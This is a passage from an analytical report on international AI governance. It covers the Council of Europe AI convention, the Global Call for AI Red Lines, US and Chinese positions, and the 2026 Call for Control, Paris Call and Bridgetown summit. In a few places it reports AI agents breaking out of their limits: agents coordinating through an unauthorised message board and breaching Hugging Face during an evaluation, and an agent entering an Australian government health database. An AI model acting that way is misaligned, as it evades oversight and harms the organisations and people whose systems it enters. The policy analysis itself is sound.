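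Even then the EU had no obligations under the convention, which needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. Once it has them, three months must pass, and the convention enters into force on the first day of the following month. If the last required ratification arrived on 10 January, the convention would enter into force on 1 May.

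Once a treaty is in force, its parties usually meet to review how well they are carrying it out.

### One promise in two forms

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments said that companies building unusually powerful AI systems had a strong responsibility to test them. Under Article 16 of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024), each party must have measures that "require, where appropriate, testing" before a system's first use and after significant changes.

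Governments that endorsed the declaration have no legal duty to ask companies to test anything, and no official is responsible for noticing if they don't. A party to the convention would have to report to the other parties on what it had done and have an independent domestic body oversee its compliance. A party that did not comply could be in breach of international law.

However, "where appropriate" lets each government decide when testing is needed. The convention also asks parties to "adopt or maintain" measures, so existing laws may be enough. According to the explanatory report, which is not an authoritative interpretation of the text, parties may even rely on non-binding measures such as guidance. A state could therefore meet a binding obligation with a voluntary code. A promise in a treaty is harder to ignore, but this one is hardly stricter than the one made at Bletchley.

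### What the convention requires

Parties to the convention must keep the use of AI consistent with their human rights obligations. They must also try to prevent people from using AI to undermine elections, the courts or the separation of powers, and protect people's ability to take part in public debate and form their own opinions. The convention adds principles on dignity, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation. Its drafters intended it to apply existing human rights to AI, not to create new ones.

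The most concrete duties concern individuals. If an AI system plays a large part in refusing someone welfare benefits, for example, and could significantly affect human rights, the authorities must keep records of how it works and how they use it. The person must have enough information to contest the decision and be able to complain to a competent authority. Parties must also try to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI and not a human.

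These rules apply fully to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other companies, each party chooses between applying the convention's principles directly and taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice and may change it at any time. Norway chose to apply the principles directly, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply the principles through its AI Act. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova connects how the treaty handles public and private actors with the setting in which states negotiated it.

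The choice gives governments a lot of freedom, but they must still address the risks from private companies somehow. Two countries could both comply even if one regulates an AI company by statute and the other gives it guidance. This is looser than the common standards that Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023.

The convention has three exemptions:

- Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law.
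- National defence is outside its scope altogether.
- Research and development on systems that nobody has yet made available for use is also outside, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The third exemption matters most for frontier AI, because a company can train a very capable model and keep it for its own research without coming under most of the convention's rules. The Hugging Face breach happened during an evaluation, so a lawyer applying the convention to a similar case would first have to show that the test could interfere with human rights, perhaps by exposing private data.

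The parties will meet as a Conference of the Parties, which can discuss problems, make recommendations and help to settle disputes. Each party must report within two years of joining and then periodically. The Conference cannot send inspectors, fine a state or order a company to do anything. Parties that disagree about what the text means must settle the matter by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. Enforcement therefore depends largely on the national oversight bodies, which must have the powers, expertise and money to do their work.

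### Who has joined

As of 23 October 2026, the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence had 21 signatories and one ratification, the EU's, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database.

| Signatories | Number | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | 15 | 0 |
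| Other states: Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | 5 | 0 |
| European Union | 1 | 1 |

The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from member states. Four more signatories must ratify, including at least three member states. Even if all four had ratified the day after that count, the convention could not enter into force before 1 February 2027.

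Eunews reported that at the signing ceremony the Council of Europe's Secretary General, Marija Pejčinović Burić, hoped ratifications would follow "quickly". Support has grown mainly through new signatures. The most recent was Albania's in June 2026, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced as the 21st.

The United States signed the convention under President Biden, and ratification would normally require the consent of two thirds of the Senate. China took no part in the negotiations. It could join only after the convention enters into force, and only if all the parties agreed to invite it.

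### What it contains on frontier AI

The convention does not mention frontier models, compute, capability thresholds or loss of human control. Its drafters named the Bletchley Declaration among their inspirations, but did not repeat its warning of catastrophic harm. The preamble encourages governments to consider wider risks, such as those to health, the environment and employment.

Governments could still use parts of the convention. Each party must assess whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Parties must also, "as appropriate", exchange information about significant risks, including those that arise in research and in private companies. This duty covers unreleased systems, despite the research exemption. A government that learned of a dangerous laboratory result would therefore have some duty to tell the other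 parties, but the convention does not give it a right to demand the result from the company.

The convention has no inspectorate, scientific panel or emergency board, so it does not resemble what the company founders asked for in 2023. Officials had begun preparatory work on it before any of those proposals appeared. It is a little closer to Trager and colleagues' scheme, because it relies on national authorities to oversee companies, but it has no trade penalties.

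The convention's preamble describes it as a framework that states may supplement with further agreements, so a willing group of states could later negotiate one on dangerous frontier AI models.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025, as the UN General Assembly met in New York, two AI policy organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. This civil society campaign asked for a treaty aimed at the gravest dangers of AI. It defined "red lines" as things that nobody may do with AI, or that no AI system may be able to do, under any circumstances. It urged governments to agree on such lines by the end of 2026 and to have them in operation, "with robust enforcement mechanisms".

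More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. The signatories include Hinton, Bengio, Ressa and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the agency that enforces the ban on chemical weapons.

Several signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines hold senior posts in AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. The campaign's *Individual Signatories* list also includes researchers at Google DeepMind, as well as Jie Tang, founder of the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai), which also signed as an organisation. The campaign's main list does not include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, or any serving head of government.

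The organisers gave examples of possible red lines but left the choice to scientists and diplomats. Some examples would ban certain uses of AI, such as giving it authority to launch nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance. Others would ban developers from building systems that copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit permission, or that people cannot immediately shut down.

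The two kinds of line would need different enforcement. A ban on mass surveillance applies to government conduct, which journalists and courts can sometimes expose. A ban on systems that can copy themselves needs tests that detect this ability before release, and such tests are still unreliable. The campaign could attract a wide range of supporters because it left the lines undefined, but this also left the hardest bargaining to governments.

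For enforcement, the organisers proposed a treaty, national regulators with power to license and audit, and an international body modelled on the IAEA to verify compliance. They thought the Network of AI institutes could help with the international body.

They also set out smaller steps towards the deadline, which had gone as follows by early December 2026:

| Suggested step | What happened |
|---|---|
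| The UN Panel publishes a brief on clear, verifiable red lines | It analysed loss of control after the Hugging Face breach, and planned briefs on other subjects |
| Governments endorse initial red lines in New Delhi | Their declaration contains none |
| The Dialogue in Geneva produces a document defining red lines | The chairs wrote a summary that no delegation had to approve |
| A UN resolution or a ministerial statement opens the way to treaty negotiations by the end of 2026 | Neither appears to have happened |

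Weeks before the deadline, governments had not made the agreement that the campaign asked for. In late November, Guterres was still urging them to establish safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). That timetable extends past the deadline, through most of 2027.

Some of the prohibitions exist separately. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural organisation, adopted a recommendation in 2021 against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Neither text is a treaty. The EU's AI Act bans certain uses, but only within the EU.

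The campaign has also talked with diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops. It says the same six dangers came up each time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. The participants had chosen to attend and agreed only on topics, so governments would still have to agree on what to prohibit.

### Treaties or softer agreements

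Supporters of a treaty want everyone to accept the same limits. In a Newsweek opinion article, *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, Fauchet (2026) argued that voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them, because a company or country that adopts a stricter standard than its rivals falls behind. Fauchet was responding to a proposal by Pachocki that developers agree not to cross certain levels of capability until they can better understand and monitor their systems. He wanted the companies to agree first and a global agreement to follow.

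The argument about equal burdens is strong, but a treaty equalises burdens only among the states that join it. Fauchet's historical evidence is weaker. He pointed out that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but fear of retaliation may explain that as much as any agreement does.

Treaties should also last longer than summit pledges. The Seoul promise on thresholds disappeared from the summit texts within nine months. A treaty still binds a state after its government changes, unless the new government formally withdraws. But withdrawal can be easy. A state can leave the Council of Europe's convention with little more than three months' notice, and the United States has left the Paris climate agreement.

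Some lawyers see a need for binding rules now. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that AI companies' own warnings demand urgent legal work between states. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, calls for a dedicated institution because national rules and corporate promises leave a gap that no single state can close. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, answer the objection that nobody could check compliance by arguing that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier models.

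Sceptics doubt that treaties can keep up with AI. The Council of Europe's committee took more than two years to produce a text, which received one ratification in the following two years. Every party must accept an amendment, so one reluctant government could keep an outdated rule in place. Fauchet himself conceded that any standard would need revising within a year or two.

Another objection is that a state that complies with a treaty could be worse off than a rival that signs and cheats. In an article on military AI, War on the Rocks asked whether policymakers should accept stricter standards when AI may give their adversaries a decisive advantage.

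New law may also be less necessary than it seems. A contributor to Just Security argued that most international rules are general enough to cover new technology, just as the rules on the use of force already apply to every kind of weapon. Harold Koh and other lawyers have taken this approach to cyber operations. According to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, they wrote statements on how existing law applies, each signed by more than 100 experts, because official attempts to develop norms were "stalemated". Lawyers can produce such statements quickly and use them to show that an act is already illegal. But existing law contains no general duty to license or test frontier models, and experts cannot create one by interpretation.

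### The test of the chemical weapons ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a long enough record to test both sides' claims. It requires every party to give up chemical weapons, including the United States and Russia, which had the largest stockpiles. The burden is therefore more equal than under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep their nuclear weapons.

The Chemical Weapons Convention took 17 years to enter into force, compared with the 15 months the Red Lines campaign gave governments. A UN-linked disarmament body in Geneva set up a working group on the ban in 1980. Governments signed the treaty in January 1993, and it entered into force in April 1997.

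Even so, the parties have destroyed every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in total, by the campaign's account. The United States finished last, in July 2023, 16 years after the original deadline. But the work had continued under five presidents, both Republican and Democratic, which supports the case for durability.

The convention also bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, including chemicals invented after 1993. Separate lists determine which substances inspectors watch most closely, and the parties can update these without ratifying a new treaty. After the 2018 poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, the parties added Novichok nerve agents to the lists in November 2019, and the change took effect the following June. An AI treaty could similarly ban an outcome in its main text and leave the technical tests to an annex. This process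 is still slow for AI, since the last stage of the Novichok change alone took seven months.

The sceptics have a point about cheating. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared its stockpile. In April 2017 sarin, a nerve agent, killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators concluded that the Syrian government was responsible. The other parties suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a mild penalty for a chemical attack. But without the treaty, inspectors would have seen far less of Syria's arsenal, and Syria would probably have had more of it left to use.

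The treaty was not the only reason the weapons were destroyed. The US Congress had already ordered the army in 1985 to dispose of its older chemical weapons, which were of doubtful military value. Governments found it easier to give up weapons they had largely stopped wanting. Under a treaty on frontier AI, the leading states would have to restrain a technology they are still spending heavily to develop.

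## The United States, China and coalitions of other states

The United States and China are the leading states in AI. According to the UN Panel, they held about 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters in 2025, and most frontier developers are based in one or the other. An organisation without them can collect evidence, compare tests, advise governments and set conditions for what companies sell in its members' markets. But neither the organisation nor its members' courts have authority over a training run in California or Hangzhou.

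The United States opposes giving power to international AI bodies, while China says it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. Neither has proposed letting foreign inspectors examine its own frontier AI developers. In the autumn of 2026, groups of other states began to agree on texts without either country.

### What the United States rejects

The Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. Two months later Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that its three pillars were faster innovation, more AI infrastructure, and American leadership in international diplomacy and security. In the part on diplomacy, the administration complained that too many international bodies had promoted burdensome rules or vague codes of conduct, or had let Chinese companies influence their standards. It told officials to use America's position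 in those bodies to argue for lighter rules.

In the speech itself, Kratsios said "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to the United Nations transcript of the debate on 24 September 2025. He argued that broad over-regulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He listed "so-called existential risk", social equity and "climate catastrophism" among the ideological fixations that he thought endangered progress. Instead of global governance, he proposed that the United States export complete packages of AI technology, which its allies could use to build their own AI systems.

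There is a serious argument against a global AI authority. A body able to stop AI development anywhere would be very powerful, and governments that censor and spy on their own citizens would help to run it. Voters can remove a national government that regulates badly, but they can't remove an international agency. A mistaken global rule would also apply everywhere, whereas countries that regulate separately can learn from one another's mistakes. And if AI speeds up medical research, delaying it would harm patients who need new treatments.

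The argument is much weaker when the harm crosses a border. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Australians cannot vote out the government that supervises OpenAI. The national sovereignty that Kratsios defended gives Australia a good reason to want some say in how American companies contain their agents.

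Buying a complete AI system from one foreign supplier gives a country only limited independence. President Macron told the General Assembly in September 2026 that every region should develop its own computing power and language models, and be able to examine the systems it uses. He wanted governments to audit models themselves "rather than depend on a handful of private actors", according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

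In the same debate, on 22 September, President Trump dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" and said his government would encourage the technology instead of restraining it, according to Xinhua. He also promised to watch it closely and to keep America's lead safely and responsibly. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026), an Associated Press report, says that Kratsios told the Council the next day that worries about control were no reason to pause development or to constrain it with a new global governance structure. He accepted that governments should talk about AI in the Council and elsewhere, but the Center on International Cooperation quotes him as saying that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States had given a similar reason in February for voting against the members of the UN Panel.

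At home, the administration has relied largely on the companies' cooperation. That September, Trump hosted American technology executives, who agreed to follow a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety, according to AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes the agreement as mainly self-regulation. President Biden had taken the same approach in July 2023, when seven companies made safety pledges at the White House, although the two administrations describe the dangers of AI very differently.

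The code's main weakness is that executives disagree about the danger it is meant to address. AFP notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called for slower development that month, while those of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead. Nobody enforces the code, so a company that thinks the risk is exaggerated has little reason to do more than the minimum.

The American government does some oversight of its own through its institute, which tests models from five large developers under negotiated agreements, but it refuses oversight by anyone else.

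### What China supports

President Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It calls for equal rights to develop AI and for discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI. China thus endorsed the idea in the same month that Suleyman and his colleagues published their plan for IPAIS.

China made a more specific proposal in July 2025, three days after the American action plan. At a conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally headquartered there. China said its purposes would be cooperation on innovation, help for developing countries, and coordination of governance rules and technical standards. It was still a proposal when China's executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, mentioned it to the Security Council that September, and Xi promoted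 it to Asian and Pacific leaders in November.

None of those purposes involves inspecting a developer or stopping a training run. The proposed organisation would be closer to Ho and colleagues' Frontier AI Collaborative, which was meant to widen access to AI, than to the IAEA. Wider access is probably what most developing countries want from it, because a government with few chips and engineers gains more from training and equipment than from a right to inspect data centres abroad.

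Ma's speech to the Council, in the United Nations transcript, gives the fullest account of the Chinese position. He asked that AI stay under human control, that large countries be prudent in its military use, and that the Council watch for misuse by terrorists and criminals. He promised developing countries 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy. He also told governments to reject "decoupling" and "high fences around a small yard", the usual term for American restrictions on sales of advanced chips and other sensitive technology. China's idea of fair governance therefore includes ending the controls that limit its access to computing power.

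China's actions at the UN have matched its speeches. In March 2024 it co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, the General Assembly's first on the subject. That July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on building AI capacity in poorer countries, which the United States supported. China also welcomed the resolution that created the UN Panel and the Dialogue, and it voted for the Panel's members in February 2026. The two governments were on the same side in 2024, but the American position has since changed.

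China gives up little by supporting the UN. Developing countries form the majority in the General Assembly, and China can veto Security Council resolutions. It has no such influence in smaller groups that exclude it, like the Network. Supporting the UN also commits China to nothing specific while the UN's AI bodies can only study and discuss. China's response to a proposal that includes verification would be a better test of its sincerity, and it did not sign the one that appeared in September 2026.

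Russia has a similar preference and states it more openly. In the 2025 debate its representative said that Western states were overrepresented among the Council's 15 members and might use the Council to protect their lead in technology. He called the Bletchley and Paris meetings non-inclusive, and asked who would decide which uses of AI were "responsible". A year later, according to a Chinese-language Xinhua report (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*), another Russian diplomat, Alexander Lepkin, told the Council that each state should decide its own controls and that talks must proceed by consensus among governments. The question of who decides is fair, but a consensus rule would let any single government, including Russia's, block the answer.

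### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first bilateral meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Center on International Cooperation counted "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents" among the developments of the UN General Assembly's high-level week in the autumn of 2026, alongside the coalitions of like-minded states and the UN's own work.

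Rival states could naturally start cooperating on AI by communicating about incidents. When an AI agent breaks into a government network, the victim has to judge quickly whether a hostile state sent it or a company lost control of it, and a wrong guess could lead to retaliation. Both sides benefit from being able to ask each other, and this doesn't require them to slow their research or admit inspectors. In 1971, eight months before they signed their first limits on missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon.

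The history of US-Soviet arms control is only mildly encouraging. Satellites let the United States and the Soviet Union count each other's missile silos, so they could check the limits they agreed in 1972 without trusting each other. Nobody yet has a comparable way to check limits on AI. A deal between two governments also does nothing for third countries such as Australia, which may suffer an AI incident but have no part in the deal.

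### The Call for Control

Interest in AI among the other UN members rose steeply. The Center on International Cooperation counted mentions of AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's September 2026 debate, compared with five in 2022. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) later put the number of leaders who mentioned AI at 135, up from three in 2017.

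The strongest text of that week came from Norway and Finland. On 21 September the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) appeared with signatures from leaders or ministers of 20 states and from Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. They wrote that AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real systems without permission. They made three requests:

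1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

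The third request is the closest that a group of governments has come to the agency that OpenAI's founders described in 2023. It revives capability thresholds, which had been missing from the summit declarations since Seoul, and would require states to meet when a developer crossed one.

A meeting is a mild consequence, though, and the signatories did not define the thresholds. The company would normally be the first to learn that its model had crossed one, so the institution would depend on the testing and reporting in the first two requests. Enabling verification could mean employing inspectors or merely publishing a method. Testing can be mandatory only if a law requires it, but the leaders addressed that request to companies and did not promise to pass such a law. The text also refers only to exploring the creation of an institution, so it commits nobody to creating one.

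The signatories are a more varied group than the ministers who agreed to work on thresholds in Seoul. They include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and the Netherlands, but also Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, Singapore, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the number of countries as 21, possibly counting Finland twice because its president and prime minister both signed. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. Half of the Network's ten members had therefore backed the idea of an international institution, but its coordinator, the United Kingdom, was not among them.

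The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement in 2027, during Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. That may explain why Britain didn't sign the Call for Control, since a government that hopes to mediate between the United States and other countries has a reason not to commit to a text the Americans dislike. Leaders of other countries could still endorse the Call after its publication.

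### The Security Council on 23 September

France held the Council's presidency that month and used it to arrange the meeting at which Bengio, Altman and Amodei spoke. Russia had argued a year earlier that AI in general did not fit the Council's mandate. France answered that AI is a matter of international security because it makes dangerous knowledge about hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. The case for a meeting was stronger than in 2025 because in July OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broken into Hugging Face, whose chief executive, Clément Delangue, also spoke at the meeting.

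Bengio named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of control over AI systems as threats that no country could contain alone. Altman asked for fast, accurate reporting of AI incidents and for secure channels for governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure to warn one another of new vulnerabilities. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes both requests and Amodei's plan for cooperation. Amodei wanted to start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He then wanted ways for states to evaluate frontier models and verify the results, and common standards for testing and for dealing with misuse and loss of control.

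Amodei's first step looks easy because the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already bans biological weapons, however they are designed. A new agreement would add something only if it also required developers to stop their models from helping people make them. The convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it, so even a ban that everyone supports needs some way to verify compliance.

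The governments replied in line with their established positions. 尚 and 谭 report that the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to write common rules within the UN and strengthen safeguards. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for solidarity and equal attention to development and security. Kratsios rejected any new structure. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that company heads were warning governments not to rely on them to prevent disaster, and that "they are right". He wanted the G20 to agree on a single set of global standards, according to Borenstein and Peltz.

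The American chief executives were asking for more international cooperation than their own government would accept, which weakens the claim that international safety standards are simply a foreign attempt to hold back American industry. It doesn't prove that the executives want strict rules, since a company may prefer one set of global standards, especially one it helped to write, to many national ones.

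### The Paris Call

Macron hosted a meeting of governments and companies at the Élysée Palace on 9 November. About 50 people took part, many by video. The French presidency published the resulting text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Britain signed it, although both Britain and the United States had refused to sign the separate Paris Statement of February 2025.

The signatories made three commitments. Each contains at least one fairly firm promise and some wording that lets a signatory do less.

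| Commitment | Firmest promise | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| A common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | Signatories will publish their non-sensitive test findings in a standard format, in a shared public repository | Nobody defines "non-sensitive", and there is no date |
| Responsibility for everyone involved, according to their role | Developers will disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, and will be able to shut down models they control | They will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
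| Information sharing, incident reporting and early warning | Governments will offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels | Signatories will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |

The promise about independent evaluation has a second qualification, which is that developers will support it "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", in the version published by the Government of the Netherlands. A company that already lets one institute test its models for a few weeks could comply without changing anything, and one that allows no outside testing could say that it judged an evaluation inappropriate. Seven weeks earlier, the Call for Control had asked for mandatory testing, and five of the governments on the Dutch list had signed both texts.

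The shutdown promise is stronger. It covers training and internal use as well as products on sale, so it applies to the stage where the Hugging Face breach began, which the Council of Europe's convention mostly exempts. But the promise applies only to operations the developer controls, so it doesn't help with models whose weights anyone can download. For those models, developers only acknowledged the risk that users will remove the safeguards.

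The signatories also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised. How much this requires depends on the authority. An American company could meet it under light American standards, unless another country where it does business had stricter ones. Governments recognised a need for laws that make clear who is accountable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders, but did not say who should pay damages.

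Lists of the Paris Call's signatories differ. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six states (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies. The Dutch government lists nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Stanciuc's tenth company is Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. The Dutch list is the better guide to which governments signed on 9 November, because the Dutch government was one of them.

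Others joined afterwards, and by 23 November Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The number of states may be slightly lower than 18, since in some countries both a president and a prime minister could sign.

The United States did not sign, although its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Fewer American companies gave their support than in 2023, when Google DeepMind and Meta both backed the statement on testing at Bletchley.

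CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, which helped launch the Red Lines campaign, said that the Paris Call was too weak. It sets no shared limit on risk, so two signatories could test the same model, agree on the result and still disagree about whether to release it. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft accepted it without waiting for their own government, and no foreign government yet has a better way to influence them.

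### Bridgetown and the one-year deadline

Two weeks later, on 23 November, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, intended to close the gap between AI's growing risks and many countries' capacity to respond. More than 250 delegates came from governments, companies, AI safety bodies, universities and civil society, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), another Xinhua report in Chinese.

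At the summit, Guterres asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support for countries that could not apply these measures on their own. He also wanted companies and governments to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. He didn't think one model of regulation would suit every country.

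In his call from Bridgetown, he asked member states to "begin discussions" on the framework, as allAfrica reported from the UN's news service. In a speech the same day, he asked them to develop it "within the next year", according to AFP. Governments could meet the first request simply by adding an item to an agenda, but the second would require 193 states to agree on a text by November 2027.

Governments will have some opportunities for talks in 2027. The second Dialogue meets in New York in May, the General Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact in the session that opens in September, and Britain will hold the G20 presidency throughout the year. But Guterres will have left office by then, and governments had not chosen his successor when he spoke. He said he would advise the next secretary-general to treat control of AI as necessary for "humanity to maintain control of our world".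 AFP judged international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China competed for the lead.

The next day Guterres told the Security Council that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carry the greatest responsibility, according to Xinhua. That is a reasonable moral claim, but the framework can't make those countries accept it.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, supported two more practical measures in a conversation on stage. She agreed that a frontier company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. The ability to say "that's it. No more" had to be a condition of the sale, she said. A small country could write that condition into a contract or a law, which would give it a remedy that needs no inspectorate. However,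 switching off the service in Barbados would not stop an agent running on computers elsewhere, and a country with fewer than 300,000 people has little bargaining power on its own.

The summit's formal text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urged governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in the AI capacity of poorer countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of shared AI chips that would give every country a basic amount of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Some of these proposals are safety policy as well as development policy. In a brief published the day before, the UN Panel pointed out that models can be less safe in African languages and Caribbean creoles, and that local testing would show where they fail. In its exercises, the Network had also found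 that safeguards were often weaker in languages other than English.

Mottley said that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's transport and communications minister, Lulu Ranne, thought the summit had heeded the Call for Control. This is a favourable interpretation from a government that had helped launch the Call for Control. The parts of the Call to Action that Xinhua reported concern investment, not thresholds or verification.

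### Can a coalition draw in the large powers?

Macron answered in a video message to Bridgetown that companies should have to agree to the principles of the Paris Call before they could sell in the signatories' countries. His proposal would resemble the 2023 scheme by Trager and colleagues, in which members refuse to trade with a state that fails to regulate its AI industry, but Macron would put pressure on companies directly.

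A coalition of other states could work without American or Chinese consent. Frontier developers need foreign customers to recoup their investment, and Britain, Canada, France and Japan are large markets. If all four required the same independent tests, running them once would cost a developer less than negotiating with each country. The developer would then want its domestic competitors to do the same, and might lobby its own government for a matching rule. Small countries such as Barbados could join on the same terms and gain bargaining power they lack alone.

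The coalition has also grown quickly. Britain, France and Japan, three of the six large countries that stayed out of the Call for Control in September, signed the Paris Call in November. But the Paris Call is weaker. It praises the earlier call without repeating its request for an international institution, and it replaces mandatory testing with testing where appropriate. The summit declarations had similarly weakened as more governments signed them.

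The history of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) gives some support to those who want to start an AI treaty without every state. France and China stayed out when the NPT came into force in 1970, but both joined in 1992, by which time most of the world belonged and remaining outside had become an embarrassment. However, they joined on easy terms, as recognised nuclear powers that could keep their weapons. A treaty on frontier AI that made the same exception for the leading states would not cover most of the models it was written for. A 22-year wait for them to join would also be long, given how quickly AI is changing.

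The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines shows how a coalition can weaken. More than 120 states signed it in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China, and for years even some states that had not joined mostly respected it. Finland, which helped to launch the Call for Control, left the treaty in January 2026. Russia, its neighbour and most dangerous rival, had never joined and was at war in Ukraine, and Finland decided that it could no longer safely observe a ban that Russia ignored. Governments may reason the same way about AI if they come to see it mainly as a weapon.

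Market access has two further limits. It applies only to models that a company sells, but a developer can do dangerous work on a model it has not released, so a foreign buyer would have to demand evidence about unreleased models as a condition for buying the others. The threat to exclude a company also has to be believable. Countries that shut out the best models would lose a useful defence against hackers, who might be using the same models. The American government might also retaliate, since Vance had said in Paris that it would not accept tighter foreign rules for its technology companies. Exclusion would not work against Chinese models that anyone can download, because there is no seller to exclude.

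A coalition of states without the United States or China can do most about AI products sold in its members' markets and harm on their territory. Its members can require tests before sale, make developers liable in their courts and warn one another of incidents, all without American or Chinese permission. They have almost no influence over what Chinese developers do at home, and their influence over American developers depends largely on the companies' goodwill and need for customers.

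Under Britain's plan for the G20, either the United States or China could remove a passage on verification, because both are members and the G20 works by consensus. The coalition's members, which signed the Call for Control, would then have to choose between accepting a global standard without verification and keeping their own stricter terms for companies that want to sell to them.
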